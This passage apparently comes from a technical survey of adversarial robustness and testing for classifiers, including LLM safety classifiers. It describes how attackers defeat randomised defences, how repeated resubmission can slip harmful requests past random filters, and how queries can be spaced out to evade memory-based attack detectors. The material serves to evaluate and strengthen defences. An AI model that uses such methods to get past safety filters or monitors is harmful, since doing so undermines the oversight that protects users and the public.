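The fixed classifier may be more complicated than those in the mixture. If the mixture picks one of several networks at random, the fixed classifier is a weighted vote among all of them. This vote takes more computation, since every network has to run instead of just one. If the mixture adds random noise to the input, the fixed classifier is a form of randomised smoothing, perhaps with a threshold other than one half.

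A developer who can't use the more complicated classifier may still benefit from mixing. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues give a formula for how much:

$$R_{\mathrm{adv}}(\text{mixture})=\text{average risk of the members}-\text{average gap}.$$

The gap for an input is the share of the mixture that an attacker can fool with a separate change for each member, minus the largest share that a single change can fool. In the coin-flip game, the attacker can fool both members separately but only half of the mixture at once, so the gap is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. A mixture has a lower adversarial risk than its best member only if its average gap is larger than its members' average risk minus the best member's risk. If two equally likely members have adversarial risks of 30 and 50 per cent, their average risk is 40 per cent, so the average gap has to exceed 40 − 30 = 10 percentage points.

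Gnecco Heredia and colleagues also describe a set of four points on which no linear classifier has an adversarial risk below 1/3, but an even mixture of two linear classifiers has a risk of 1/4. Their theorem implies that one of two fixed rules does at least as well as this mixture. The first rule labels a point "plus" if either linear classifier does, and the second only if both do.

With three or more labels, randomness can help even if the developer can use any classifier. In the earlier case, an attacker can turn any two of three examples from different classes into a common input, but not all three. A fixed classifier gives each of the three common inputs one label. An example is safe only if both of the common inputs it can become get its label, so at most one example is safe and the risk is at least 2/3. A classifier that chooses at random between the two possible labels for each common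 input has a risk of 1/2. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) uses graph theory to study such cases and concludes that randomness can be crucial when there are more than two classes.

### The gain that disappeared under a better attack

Pinot and colleagues tested their idea by training one network on adversarial examples and a second, in the ordinary way, on images altered to fool the first. The mixture used the first network 80 per cent of the time. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 0.031 per pixel, its accuracy under attack was 0.55, compared with 0.42 for a single adversarially trained network. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 0.83 to 0.80.

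In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) trained new mixtures by the same method and attacked them in two ways. The first attack followed the gradient of the loss averaged over the two networks, as the attack in the original evaluation did. The second was a new attack designed for random mixtures. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel.

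| Network design | Single network | Mixture, averaged-loss attack | Mixture, new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 45.66% | 61.10% | 40.71% |
| MobileNetV1 | 49.23% | 59.27% | 44.59% |
| VGG-16 | 49.02% | 57.82% | 42.93% |
| ResNet-18 | 51.73% | 61.61% | 47.43% |
| WideResNet-28-4 | 51.88% | 63.86% | 48.65% |

Under the new attack, every mixture was less accurate than the single network. Dbouk and Shanbhag found the same on three other image collections, including ImageNet. The mixtures in the table used the adversarially trained network about 90 per cent of the time. If the second network had failed on every image, the ResNet-20 mixture's accuracy would have been about 0.9 × 45.66, or 41.1 per cent, which is close to the measured 40.71. Dbouk and Shanbhag also varied the proportions, and accuracy under the new attack was highest when the second network was never used.

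The averaged-loss attack did badly because a change to the input can raise the average loss without raising the chance of an error. Suppose an input is at the origin of a plane, and the defense labels it with one of two linear classifiers, chosen at random with equal chance. One changes its label when the first coordinate exceeds 1, the other when the second coordinate exceeds 1, and the attacker can move the input a distance of 1.2. Moving it straight along either axis changes one classifier's label, so the attack succeeds half the time. But the gradient of the averaged loss points diagonally between the axes and leads to about (0.85, 0.85), where both classifiers are still right. The input therefore appears perfectly robust under the averaged-loss attack, although moving it along an axis would cause an error half the time.

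Repeating the averaged-loss attack from ten random starting points slightly raised the mixture's measured accuracy, from 61.10 to 62.95 per cent, because the extra starts found images that had a higher average loss but caused fewer errors. The new attack takes the networks one at a time, looks for a change that fools each, and keeps the change only if the mixture's overall accuracy does not rise. For linear classifiers with two labels that all classify the original input correctly, Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that the attack fools at least one whenever that is possible, but it may miss the change that fools the most classifiers.

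They also tested a random choice among three networks that other researchers had trained to have different weaknesses. Each network failed completely on images altered to fool it, but was about 87 per cent accurate on images altered to fool one of the others. If attackers could target only one network at a time, the mixture would be right about 58 per cent of the time. The new attack reduced its accuracy to 14.88 per cent, so a single change often fooled several networks. Resistance to attacks made for another network is therefore poor evidence of a large gap.

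In *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023) propose a new way to train such mixtures and report that it works against strong attacks across several networks and image datasets. The 2020 mixtures also looked strong in their designers' own tests, so other researchers need to confirm this result with their own attacks.

### Averaging away the noise

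Many earlier defences instead added random noise inside the network or randomly resized the image, which masked the gradient by making it vary from run to run.

An attacker can often undo the masking by averaging the gradient over many draws, a technique called expectation over transformation. Suppose the true gradient for one pixel is 1, and the random draws add noise with a standard deviation of 10. A single gradient then has the correct sign only 54 per cent of the time. Averaging 400 draws reduces that standard deviation to 0.5, and the sign is correct 98 per cent of the time. The attacker needs more computation but does not need to know which draw the classifier will make next.

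Attacks that average over the random draws defeat a defence that works only by confusing the attacker's gradient. If the noise also lowers the chance of an error at the worst allowed input, that protection remains. Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretical evidence for adversarial robustness through randomization*, tested networks with added noise against such attacks and reported that they remained competitive with other defences of the time.

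Some defences combine random draws with a long chain of computation. Diffusion-based cleaning, for example, adds noise to an image and then uses an image generator to remove it over many steps before the image is classified. A gradient-based attack has to compute gradients through all these steps and average them over many runs, which takes a lot of computation. A tester who cuts the calculation short may conclude that the defence is strong when the attack was just weak.

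### A single draw or a vote

Added noise can also give a guarantee for a single try. In their 2021 paper, Pinot and colleagues prove that if a classifier adds Gaussian noise of strength σ to its input, an attacker who moves the input by a Euclidean distance of up to r can raise its risk by at most

$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{r}{2\sigma}\right)-1.$$

For σ = 0.5 and r = 0.4, this is 31 percentage points. They report clean accuracy above 82 per cent on CIFAR-10 and guaranteed accuracy of 45 per cent for changes of length up to 0.5.

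This guarantee is much weaker against an attacker who tries repeatedly. In the earlier example of randomised smoothing, the base classifier labelled 90 per cent of the noisy copies of an image "cat", and an attacker who moved the image by 0.4 could lower this to about 68 per cent. If the developer runs the base classifier on only one noisy copy per try, ten tries with the altered image have about a 98 per cent chance of producing at least one wrong label. Even with the original image, the chance is 65 per cent. A vote over all noisy copies returns "cat" for both images, however many times the attacker tries.

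*Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) analyses a way to turn a randomised classifier into a fixed one. The developer draws t sets of random numbers in advance, and the fixed classifier always returns the majority label over those sets. If t grows with the logarithm of the number of options the attacker has, then with high probability the fixed classifier's adversarial risk is closely related to the original's.

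The number of draws needed, t, grows only with the logarithm of the number of images the attacker may submit, so it stays manageable. Suppose the randomised classifier is right with probability 75 per cent on every such image. By a standard bound, a vote over t independent draws is wrong on any one of these images with probability at most $e^{-t/8}$. If the attacker may change each pixel value by up to 8/255, there are up to $17^{3072}$ such images for a single CIFAR-10 original. About 70,000 draws are enough to make the vote right on all of them at once with 95 per cent probability. But voting helps only where the randomised classifier is right more than half the time. If it is right 40 per cent of the time, a large vote will almost always be wrong.

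Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues conclude in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) that randomness can make a defence more vulnerable to an attacker who keeps trying, and that a defence often doesn't need it to be robust. They recommend that developers avoid randomness where possible, and that those who use it also test a version without it. That version is easier to test because the same input always gives the same result, so the tester can directly measure the effect of a small change.

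Randomness remains useful if the attacker has few tries or if a failed try has serious consequences. If a bank freezes an account after the first rejected transaction, a fraudster has a 50 per cent chance of success when a coin flip picks the classifier, whereas the same fraudster would be certain to beat either classifier used alone. But the limit on tries has to cover everyone working together, because ten people with one try each do as well as one person with ten.

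### How many times should a tester repeat an input?

A classifier's output can vary between runs even if nobody meant it to. Language models usually choose each word by a random draw, so a safety classifier that writes out its reasoning may reach different decisions about the same prompt. Rounding can also cause this. The network that Szász and colleagues altered gave different labels depending on how many images the computer processed together.

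Suppose a safety classifier wrongly allows a certain prompt in 1 per cent of runs. A tester who runs the prompt once will miss the failure 99 per cent of the time. Claude 2's testers sampled five responses per prompt, which would reveal a failure this rare only 4.9 per cent of the time. A 95 per cent chance of finding it requires about 300 runs. This calculation uses the earlier formula for clean tests, but with repeated runs of one prompt instead of a sample of different prompts.

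Testing each prompt once can still give a good estimate of the average failure rate, but the average does not show how failures are spread across prompts. Two safety classifiers can have the same 1 per cent average, one because it always fails on the same 1 per cent of prompts and the other because it can fail at random on any prompt.

| | Always fails on 1% of prompts | Fails 1% of the time on every prompt |
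|---|---|---|
| Expected failures on 1,000 prompts, one run each | 10 | 10 |
| Prompts expected to fail both times, two runs each | 10 | 0.1 |
| Share of prompts that fail at least once in 300 tries | 1% | 95% |

Someone who keeps resubmitting the same harmful request would almost always get it past the second classifier but rarely past the first. Testers can't tell the two classifiers apart by running each prompt once, but they usually can by running each prompt twice.

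The number of repeats should also reflect how many tries an attacker gets. If a prompt succeeds with probability p on each try, k independent tries succeed with probability

$$s=1-(1-p)^k.$$

To show with 95 per cent confidence that s is below some limit, a tester needs a clean run of

$$n=k\,\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-s)}$$

tries. For a limit of 1 per cent, that is 299 tries if the attacker gets one, and 2,981 if the attacker gets ten. These numbers are for a single prompt. For 500 prompts, the second standard would require about 1.5 million runs, so a tester will usually have to choose a few important prompts to repeat this often.

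If the tester only wants the average failure rate, a small pilot test can show how many repeats are worthwhile. Let μ be the average failure rate and d the share of prompts on which two runs disagree. With N randomly chosen prompts and m runs of each, the variance of the estimated rate is

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(V+\frac{d}{2m}\right),\qquad V=\mu(1-\mu)-\frac d2.$$

V measures how much the failure rate differs between prompts, and d/2 measures how much the result varies between runs of the same prompt. Repeats reduce only the second part. If new prompts cost nothing, the tester should therefore run each prompt once and spend the rest of the budget on new ones. If a new prompt costs as much as c runs, the best number of repeats is about

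$$m=\sqrt{\frac{c\,d}{2V}}.$$

For example, if a tenth of all prompts fail 10 per cent of the time and the rest never fail, then μ is 1 per cent, d is 1.8 per cent and V is 0.0009. If writing and checking a prompt costs as much as 40 runs, the tester should run each prompt about 20 times. All these formulas assume independent runs. If the computer returns a stored answer or reuses the same random numbers, 300 runs may provide no more information than one.

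### Random forecasts and the tests they can pass

Guessing at random protects a predictor from a sequence designed to be the opposite of its guesses. Randomness also helps forecasters who give probabilities to be calibrated. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30 per cent of the days with a forecast of 30 per cent, and likewise for every other forecast. No deterministic method can guarantee this. If it rains exactly when the forecast is below 50 per cent, every forecast below 50 per cent is too low and every other forecast is too high. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster who randomises can be calibrated in the long run on any sequence. Each day's weather may even depend on the forecaster's method and past forecasts, but not on that day's random draw.

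For example, suppose a forecaster gives the chance of rain in steps of 10 per cent. It has rained 6 more times than expected on days with a 40 per cent forecast, and 3 fewer times than expected on days with a 50 per cent forecast. The forecaster now says 40 per cent with probability 1/3 and 50 per cent with probability 2/3. Rain would increase the error if the forecast is 40 per cent and reduce it if the forecast is 50 per cent, and a dry day would do the reverse. The squared errors currently total 36 + 9 = 45. After today's forecast, the expected total is 45.7 if it rains and 45.6 if it doesn't. If the forecaster had said 40 per cent without randomizing, rain would have raised the total to 52.6.

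Unless some forecast already matches its record, the forecaster can always find two neighbouring forecasts, one that has been too low and one that has been too high, because a forecast of 0 can never be too high and a forecast of 100 per cent can never be too low. Smaller steps between forecasts make them better calibrated in the long run.

Calibration is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster knows anything. Alvaro Sandroni showed in 2003 that many other tests have the same problem. Suppose a test lasts a fixed number of days and gives anyone who announces the true probabilities at least a 95 per cent chance of passing, whatever those probabilities are. Someone who knows the test but nothing about the weather can then randomise their forecasts so that they also have at least a 95 per cent chance of passing, for every possible sequence of weather.

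The argument is close to the one for the mixing game. If an opponent who sets the chance of rain had to reveal it first, the forecaster could announce it and pass. Once both sides can randomise, the order in which they commit makes no difference, so the forecaster must have a random strategy that does as well without knowing the chance of rain. For example, a one-day test could fail anyone who puts the chance of rain at 50 per cent or more on a dry day, or below 50 per cent on a rainy one. An expert who knows the true probability passes at least half the time. An ignorant forecaster who flips a coin to choose between saying 40 per cent and 60 per cent passes exactly half the time, whatever the weather.

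Wojciech Olszewski and Sandroni extended this in 2008 to tests without a fixed end. Their result covers tests that decide whether to reject a forecaster on a given day using only the weather and the forecasts up to then. A forecaster can't reliably pass some tests outside this class by randomising. These tests may, for example, use the forecaster's predictions for later days.

A tester can also avoid the problem by ruling out some possibilities in advance. If the tester knows that the chance of rain is the same every day, they can ask for that number on the first day and compare it with the share of rainy days after 1,000 days. An ignorant forecaster would have to guess the number and would usually fail. Sandroni's theorem does not apply, because this test would be unfair to an expert in a place where the chance of rain changes from day to day.

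These strategies generally require a forecaster to use past results, so they don't work for a fixed safety classifier that gets no feedback on whether its decisions were right. Such a classifier can still be calibrated without being useful. If one in a hundred prompts in ordinary traffic is harmful, a classifier that assigns every prompt a 1 per cent probability of being harmful is perfectly calibrated on that traffic, but it doesn't distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones.

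## What is a test result worth once the classifier changes?

A test result describes the classifier that the tester ran. If developers follow NIST's advice to update safeguards continuously, users will often face a different version. Even without a patch, some classifiers adjust themselves to each input, and others store earlier queries and use them to classify later ones.

### Does finding and fixing failures ever end?

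A developer who patches a filter after every mistake might hope to run out of mistakes. Suppose the correct rule is to block messages with at least k links, where k is a whole number from 1 to 8. The developer keeps a list of the values of k that fit every label revealed so far, and the filter follows the majority of them:

1. A message with 4 links arrives. Four candidates would block it and four would allow it. The filter allows it, but it is spam, so k is at most 4.
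2. A message with 2 links arrives. The filter blocks it, but it is legitimate, so k is 3 or 4.
3. A message with 3 links arrives. The filter allows it, but it is spam, so k is 3.

The filter has made three mistakes and will never make another. Littlestone (1988) proves in *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound* that if one of N candidates is always right, this halving rule makes at most log₂ N mistakes, because each mistake rules out at least half of the remaining candidates. With 1,048,576 candidates the limit is 20, even if an attacker chooses the inputs and their order.

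The limit on mistakes disappears if the filter blocks messages whose suspicion score is above some threshold and the score can be any real number. An attacker can always submit a message whose score is in the middle of the range where the threshold might still lie. Whichever label the filter gives, some threshold fits all the earlier correct labels and makes this one wrong. So for any number of rounds, some threshold makes the filter wrong in every round.

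A threshold stored in a computer as a 32-bit number has at most 2³² possible values, which brings the limit back to 32 mistakes. But a network with a billion 16-bit parameters has up to 2 to the power of 16 billion possible settings, and a limit of 16 billion mistakes is too high to be useful.

Even with a low limit on total mistakes, the developer may not know whether another is coming. Littlestone points out that an attacker can repeat one harmless input for as long as they like before sending a new one. Suppose a classifier should block exactly one 128-bit number, and the developer doesn't know which. The halving rule allows every number until the forbidden one arrives, so it makes at most one mistake. That mistake could still come after ten years without one. The developer can rule out further mistakes only when all the remaining candidates give the same answer on every input that could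 arrive.

### Learning from an attack oracle

*Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) applies mistake bounds to the case where a developer doesn't know in advance how attackers can change an input. The developer has a "perfect attack oracle", a procedure that takes a classifier and a labelled example and either returns an allowed variant of the example that the classifier gets wrong or confirms that none exists. The developer runs the oracle on each training example in turn, updates the classifier after every failure, and stops after a full pass without one.

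The number of updates is at most the Littlestone dimension of the family of classifiers, which is the largest number of mistakes an attacker can force on the best possible learner. If this dimension is 20 and there are 1,000 training examples, the process needs at most 21 passes, or 21,000 calls to the oracle. The final classifier is robust on every training example. With enough examples, it also has low adversarial risk on new inputs, provided some classifier in the family has zero adversarial risk.

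So find-and-fix can end with a guarantee, but only because the oracle can confirm that no failure exists. A complete verifier can confirm this for some networks, but an attack can't, since it may miss a failure that exists. Montasser and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect oracle is generally intractable.

They also consider a developer who has no oracle but sees each successful attack, learns the correct label and updates the classifier at once. The number of successful attacks is then at most the Littlestone dimension, whatever changes the attacker can make. For a family of about a million thresholds, their results show that a skilled attacker can force at least 10 successful attacks on the best learner, but no more than 20.

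A developer who trains against an imperfect attack program gets a weaker guarantee. The finished classifier will make few errors against that program, but only if the program doesn't learn or adapt. The guarantee doesn't cover a red team that changes its approach after seeing the new classifier.

### What is left of the evidence after a fix?

Suppose a tester runs a safety classifier on 1,000 randomly drawn prompts and finds ten failures. The developer adds those ten prompts to a list of exceptions, and the classifier now passes all 1,000 tests. Its real failure rate is still about 1 per cent, because hardly anyone will send those exact prompts, but applying the rule of three to the new result would put the rate below 0.3 per cent. If the developer trains the classifier on the ten failures instead, the classifier may improve on similar prompts, but the tester would need new prompts to measure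 by how much.

A test set loses value with reuse, even if the tester never reveals the prompts. Suppose a developer submits ten versions of a classifier to the same 299-prompt test, and each version fails on 1 per cent of prompts. Each version has about a 5 per cent chance of getting through the test without a failure. If the versions fail on unrelated prompts, the chance that at least one passes is about 40 per cent.

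*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, warns that repeated use of a held-back test set can easily lead to a result that fits only that set. One of its remedies relies on limiting the information that reaches the developer. If the developer learns only "pass" or "fail" and stops at the first pass, the test set can affect nothing except which of the ten versions gets released. The chance that any version with a failure rate of 1 per cent or more passes n tests is then at most

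$$10\times 0.99^{\,n}.$$

This falls below 5 per cent at 528 prompts, so ten attempts require fewer than twice as many prompts as one. If the tester also hands over the failed prompts, the developer can tailor a patch to each, and there are then too many possible final versions for the calculation to help.

The other remedy uses differential privacy, which adds random noise to the results so that no single test prompt has much influence on what the developer learns. Both remedies protect estimates of an average rate on prompts from the same source as the test set, but they don't protect against an attacker who looks for new prompts.

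An old result can sometimes carry over to a new version. If the old version fails on at most 0.5 per cent of prompts and the two versions disagree on at most 0.1 per cent, the new one fails on at most 0.6 per cent. Measuring disagreement doesn't require correct labels, so if the versions agree on all of 2,995 unlabelled prompts, that is enough for 95 per cent confidence that they disagree on at most 0.1 per cent. This covers only average failure rates. A certificate for a neural network must be recomputed after any change to its weights, unless the proof allowed for that change.

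### How well does rapid patching work?

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) measured how much a safety classifier can learn from a single successful attack. They used six jailbreak strategies against three language models, each protected by a classifier that screened prompts. For each strategy, a language model wrote up to 1,000 variations of the observed attack, which five patching methods used in different ways.

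The best method retrained the classifier on the variations. Given one example of each strategy, it cut the attacks' success rate by a factor of more than 240 for new attacks with the same strategies, and by a factor of more than 15 for modified versions of them. The average success rate over both groups was about 1.3 per cent with the variations and 12 per cent without them. Another method, which wrote text-matching rules, also did well on the original strategies but much worse on the modified ones.

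All five methods increased the share of harmless prompts that the system refused. Peng and colleagues describe the increase for the best method as minimal. They measured it on prompts from WildChat, a collection of real user queries, and used other prompts from the same collection for retraining. They acknowledge that this probably explains part of why the increase was so small, so it may be larger for users whose queries differ from those in WildChat.

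The test attacks were all versions of strategies that the developers had already seen, so the experiment doesn't show how a patched classifier handles a new type of attack. The attacks also came from sets prepared in advance. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know how the patching works may be able to exploit it. This warning is worth taking seriously because most of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues tested had looked strong against fixed lists of attacks. After several rounds of patching, Redwood's contractors could still find a new failure in less than an hour.

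Mistake bounds also assume that the developer corrects the classifier before the next input arrives. If each correction takes a day and an attacker can send 10,000 prompts a day, a limit of 20 mistakes becomes 200,000. Peng and colleagues consider rapid response better suited to misuse that requires long interaction with the model, and say it may be inadequate by itself if a single output can cause great harm.

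Developers also make classifiers less strict, as Anthropic did in August 2026 when it reduced the number of biology requests that Fable 5 diverted. A less strict classifier can miss more harmful requests, so red-teaming of the stricter version is weaker evidence about the new one.

### Classifiers that adjust to each input

Some defences for image classifiers do extra computation on each image, such as altering it to remove a possible attack or changing values inside the network, usually in many small steps. If the classifier returns to its original state after every image, the whole system is still a fixed classifier with a longer calculation, so a test result or certificate for the whole system remains valid. But the extra steps can defeat standard attacks by making the gradient useless.

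*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) re-tested nine such defences on CIFAR-10 with attacks suited to each. The table compares each defended network's accuracy under attack with that of the same network without the defence. Attackers could change each pixel by up to 8/255, except in the last row, where the limit was 2/255.

| What the defence adjusts | Accuracy its designers reported | Accuracy when re-tested | Network without the defence | Running time |
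|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| Image | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Image | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| Network | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| Image | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Image | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
| Image | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |
| Image | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| Network | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× |

None of the five defences built on an already robust network improved it, and four made it worse. The other four defences started with fragile networks and added some robustness, but the best reached only 33.7 per cent, about half of what its designers had reported. All nine slowed the classifier, by a factor of up to 518.

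One of the original evaluations failed because most of its "attacked" images had not been altered. Its designers attacked the plain network with AutoAttack and then tried the resulting images on the defended one, but AutoAttack returns an image unaltered when the attack fails. In the re-test, the defended network scored 60.9 per cent on images produced this way and 52.2 per cent on images from an attack that always returned an altered version.

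Croce and colleagues still consider adaptive defences a promising line of research. RobustBench, the public leaderboard, excludes classifiers that run this kind of optimisation on each input, because its standard attacks may not measure their robustness correctly.

Testing is harder when a defence processes several images together or keeps its adjustments for later images. The label of one image then depends on the others, and an attacker may control some of those too, so testers have to specify how many in the threat model.

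### Classifiers that remember earlier queries

A black-box attacker usually submits many slightly different versions of one input to find the classifier's decision boundary. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposes a defence that looks for this pattern. The defence turns each query into a list of numbers representing its content, compares that list with those stored for recent queries, and raises an alarm if too many of them are too close to it.

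*Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) points out that harmless queries can also resemble one another. Storing more queries makes chance matches more likely. Suppose one in a million pairs of unrelated queries looks suspiciously similar, and a single match raises an alarm. If matches were independent, about 10 per cent of harmless queries would trigger a false alarm with 100,000 stored queries, and about 63 per cent would with a million.

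A shorter memory causes fewer false alarms but is easier to evade. If a service receives ten million queries a day and stores the last 100,000, its memory covers about 14 minutes. An attacker who sends one query every 15 minutes never has two in memory at once, and can make 1,000 queries in ten and a half days. If the service instead keeps a separate memory for each account, the attacker can spread the queries over many accounts. The defence still makes the attack slower or more expensive, which may deter some attackers.

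Developers can also adjust how similar two queries must be to count as a match. Requiring closer similarity reduces false alarms but lets an attacker avoid detection by taking slightly larger steps. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on the detection rate for a general class of these defences and relates them to the false alarm rate.

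Chen and colleagues themselves introduced "query blinding", a class of attacks meant to evade this kind of defence. *Blacklight* (2020) reports that the 2019 defence caught only a small share of the queries in an attack, partly because it cleared its memory after each alarm. In tests on malware detectors, *MalProtect* (2023) reports that a black-box attack evaded earlier memory-based defences more than 60 per cent of the time in most cases. The highest evasion rate against its own defence, which looks at more than similarity, was about 18 per cent. Its designers ran that test, so the lower figure needs independent confirmation.

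A defence that detects attacks by looking for suspicious sequences of queries cannot detect an attack that uses a single query. An attacker who develops an adversarial example on a substitute network may need only one.

Memory also affects the tester's results. If a tester submits the same prompt 300 times and the classifier blocks all but the first, it may have blocked the rest only because it recognised the repetition. An attacker who sends the prompt once would still get through. A tester therefore has to clear the memory between runs to measure how the classifier treats a single query, and leave it in place to measure how it handles a campaign.

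### Abstaining after seeing the whole batch

A classifier that learns from its errors can avoid some of them by abstaining. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum (2010), in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, study the trade-off between mistakes and abstentions for a learner that sees the correct label after each input. In the earlier case, there are 1,048,576 candidates, one of which is always right.

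| Mistakes, at most | Abstentions, at most |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0 |
| 1 | about 2,000 |
| 0 | 1,048,575 |

The first row is the halving rule. To make no mistakes, the classifier must abstain whenever the remaining candidates disagree, and each abstention may eliminate only one candidate. For the middle row, it abstains if at least 1,024 candidates are on the smaller side and otherwise follows the majority. Such abstentions can happen at most 1,023 times. If the majority is wrong, fewer than 1,024 candidates are left, and from then on the classifier abstains whenever they disagree.

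With infinitely many candidates, as for the threshold on the real line, an attacker can force mistakes or abstentions indefinitely. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) avoids this by letting the classifier see a batch of unlabelled inputs before it answers. An attacker who knows the classifier, the training data and the algorithm may replace any number of inputs in the batch with any others, not just slightly altered ones.

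The algorithm first trains an ordinary classifier h. It then does the following:

1. Look for another classifier in the same family that agrees with h on all the training examples but disagrees with it on more than a share ε of the batch, counting only inputs not yet rejected.
2. Reject every input on which the two disagree.
3. Repeat until no such classifier exists, then use h to label the remaining inputs.

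The proof assumes that the true rule belongs to the family. The true rule agrees with h on the training examples, because h makes no errors there. If h still accepted and misclassified more than a share ε of the batch, the true rule would be a classifier of the kind the algorithm looks for, so the algorithm would not have stopped. The algorithm also never rejects a training example, so it rarely rejects unaltered inputs, which come from the same source.

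For n training examples, a batch of n inputs and a family of VC dimension d, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The inputs that the classifier accepts but mislabels make up at most a share ε of the batch, and so do the unaltered inputs that it rejects, where

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{2d}{n}\log_2 (2n)}+\frac1n\log_2\frac1\delta.$$

Straight lines in the plane have a VC dimension d of 3. With δ = 0.05, ε is then 9.3 per cent for 10,000 examples and 1.1 per cent for a million. For a family with a VC dimension of one million, getting ε down to 10 per cent takes nearly seven billion training examples and a batch of the same size. A matching lower bound shows that, for some families, no algorithm can do much better than an error proportional to $\sqrt{d/n}$, whereas in ordinary learning without an attacker the error is roughly proportional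 to d/n.

There is no fixed limit on how many altered inputs the classifier rejects. An attacker who replaces the whole batch may cause the classifier to reject everything, which prevents wrong labels but makes it useless for that batch. Waiting for a batch is also impractical for a chatbot that must reply at once, though Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a daily check could flag doubtful decisions afterwards.

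The batch is necessary because an attacker who finds one error can repeat it. Each copy looks normal alone, but many copies stand out in a batch. Goldwasser and colleagues tested this on handwritten letters. They took one misclassified example of each of eight letters and made 3,000 copies of each example, slightly changing one pixel in each copy. These copies made up half of the test inputs. SelectiveNet, a network that can abstain but doesn't use the batch, had an error rate of 0.02 per cent on ordinary letters and 76.78 per cent in this test. The second figure presumably counts only the copies, since half of the inputs were ordinary letters. A simple version of the batch method trained a second classifier to distinguish the batch from the training data and rejected the inputs it classified as new. With a suitable threshold, this method made few errors and rejected few ordinary letters.

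The theorem also assumes that the true rule stays the same between training and testing, an assumption that fails if a platform changes its policy on what to block. If even the best classifier in the family misclassifies 1 per cent of inputs, no algorithm can guarantee that the error rate and the rate of needless rejections are both below about 3.5 per cent.
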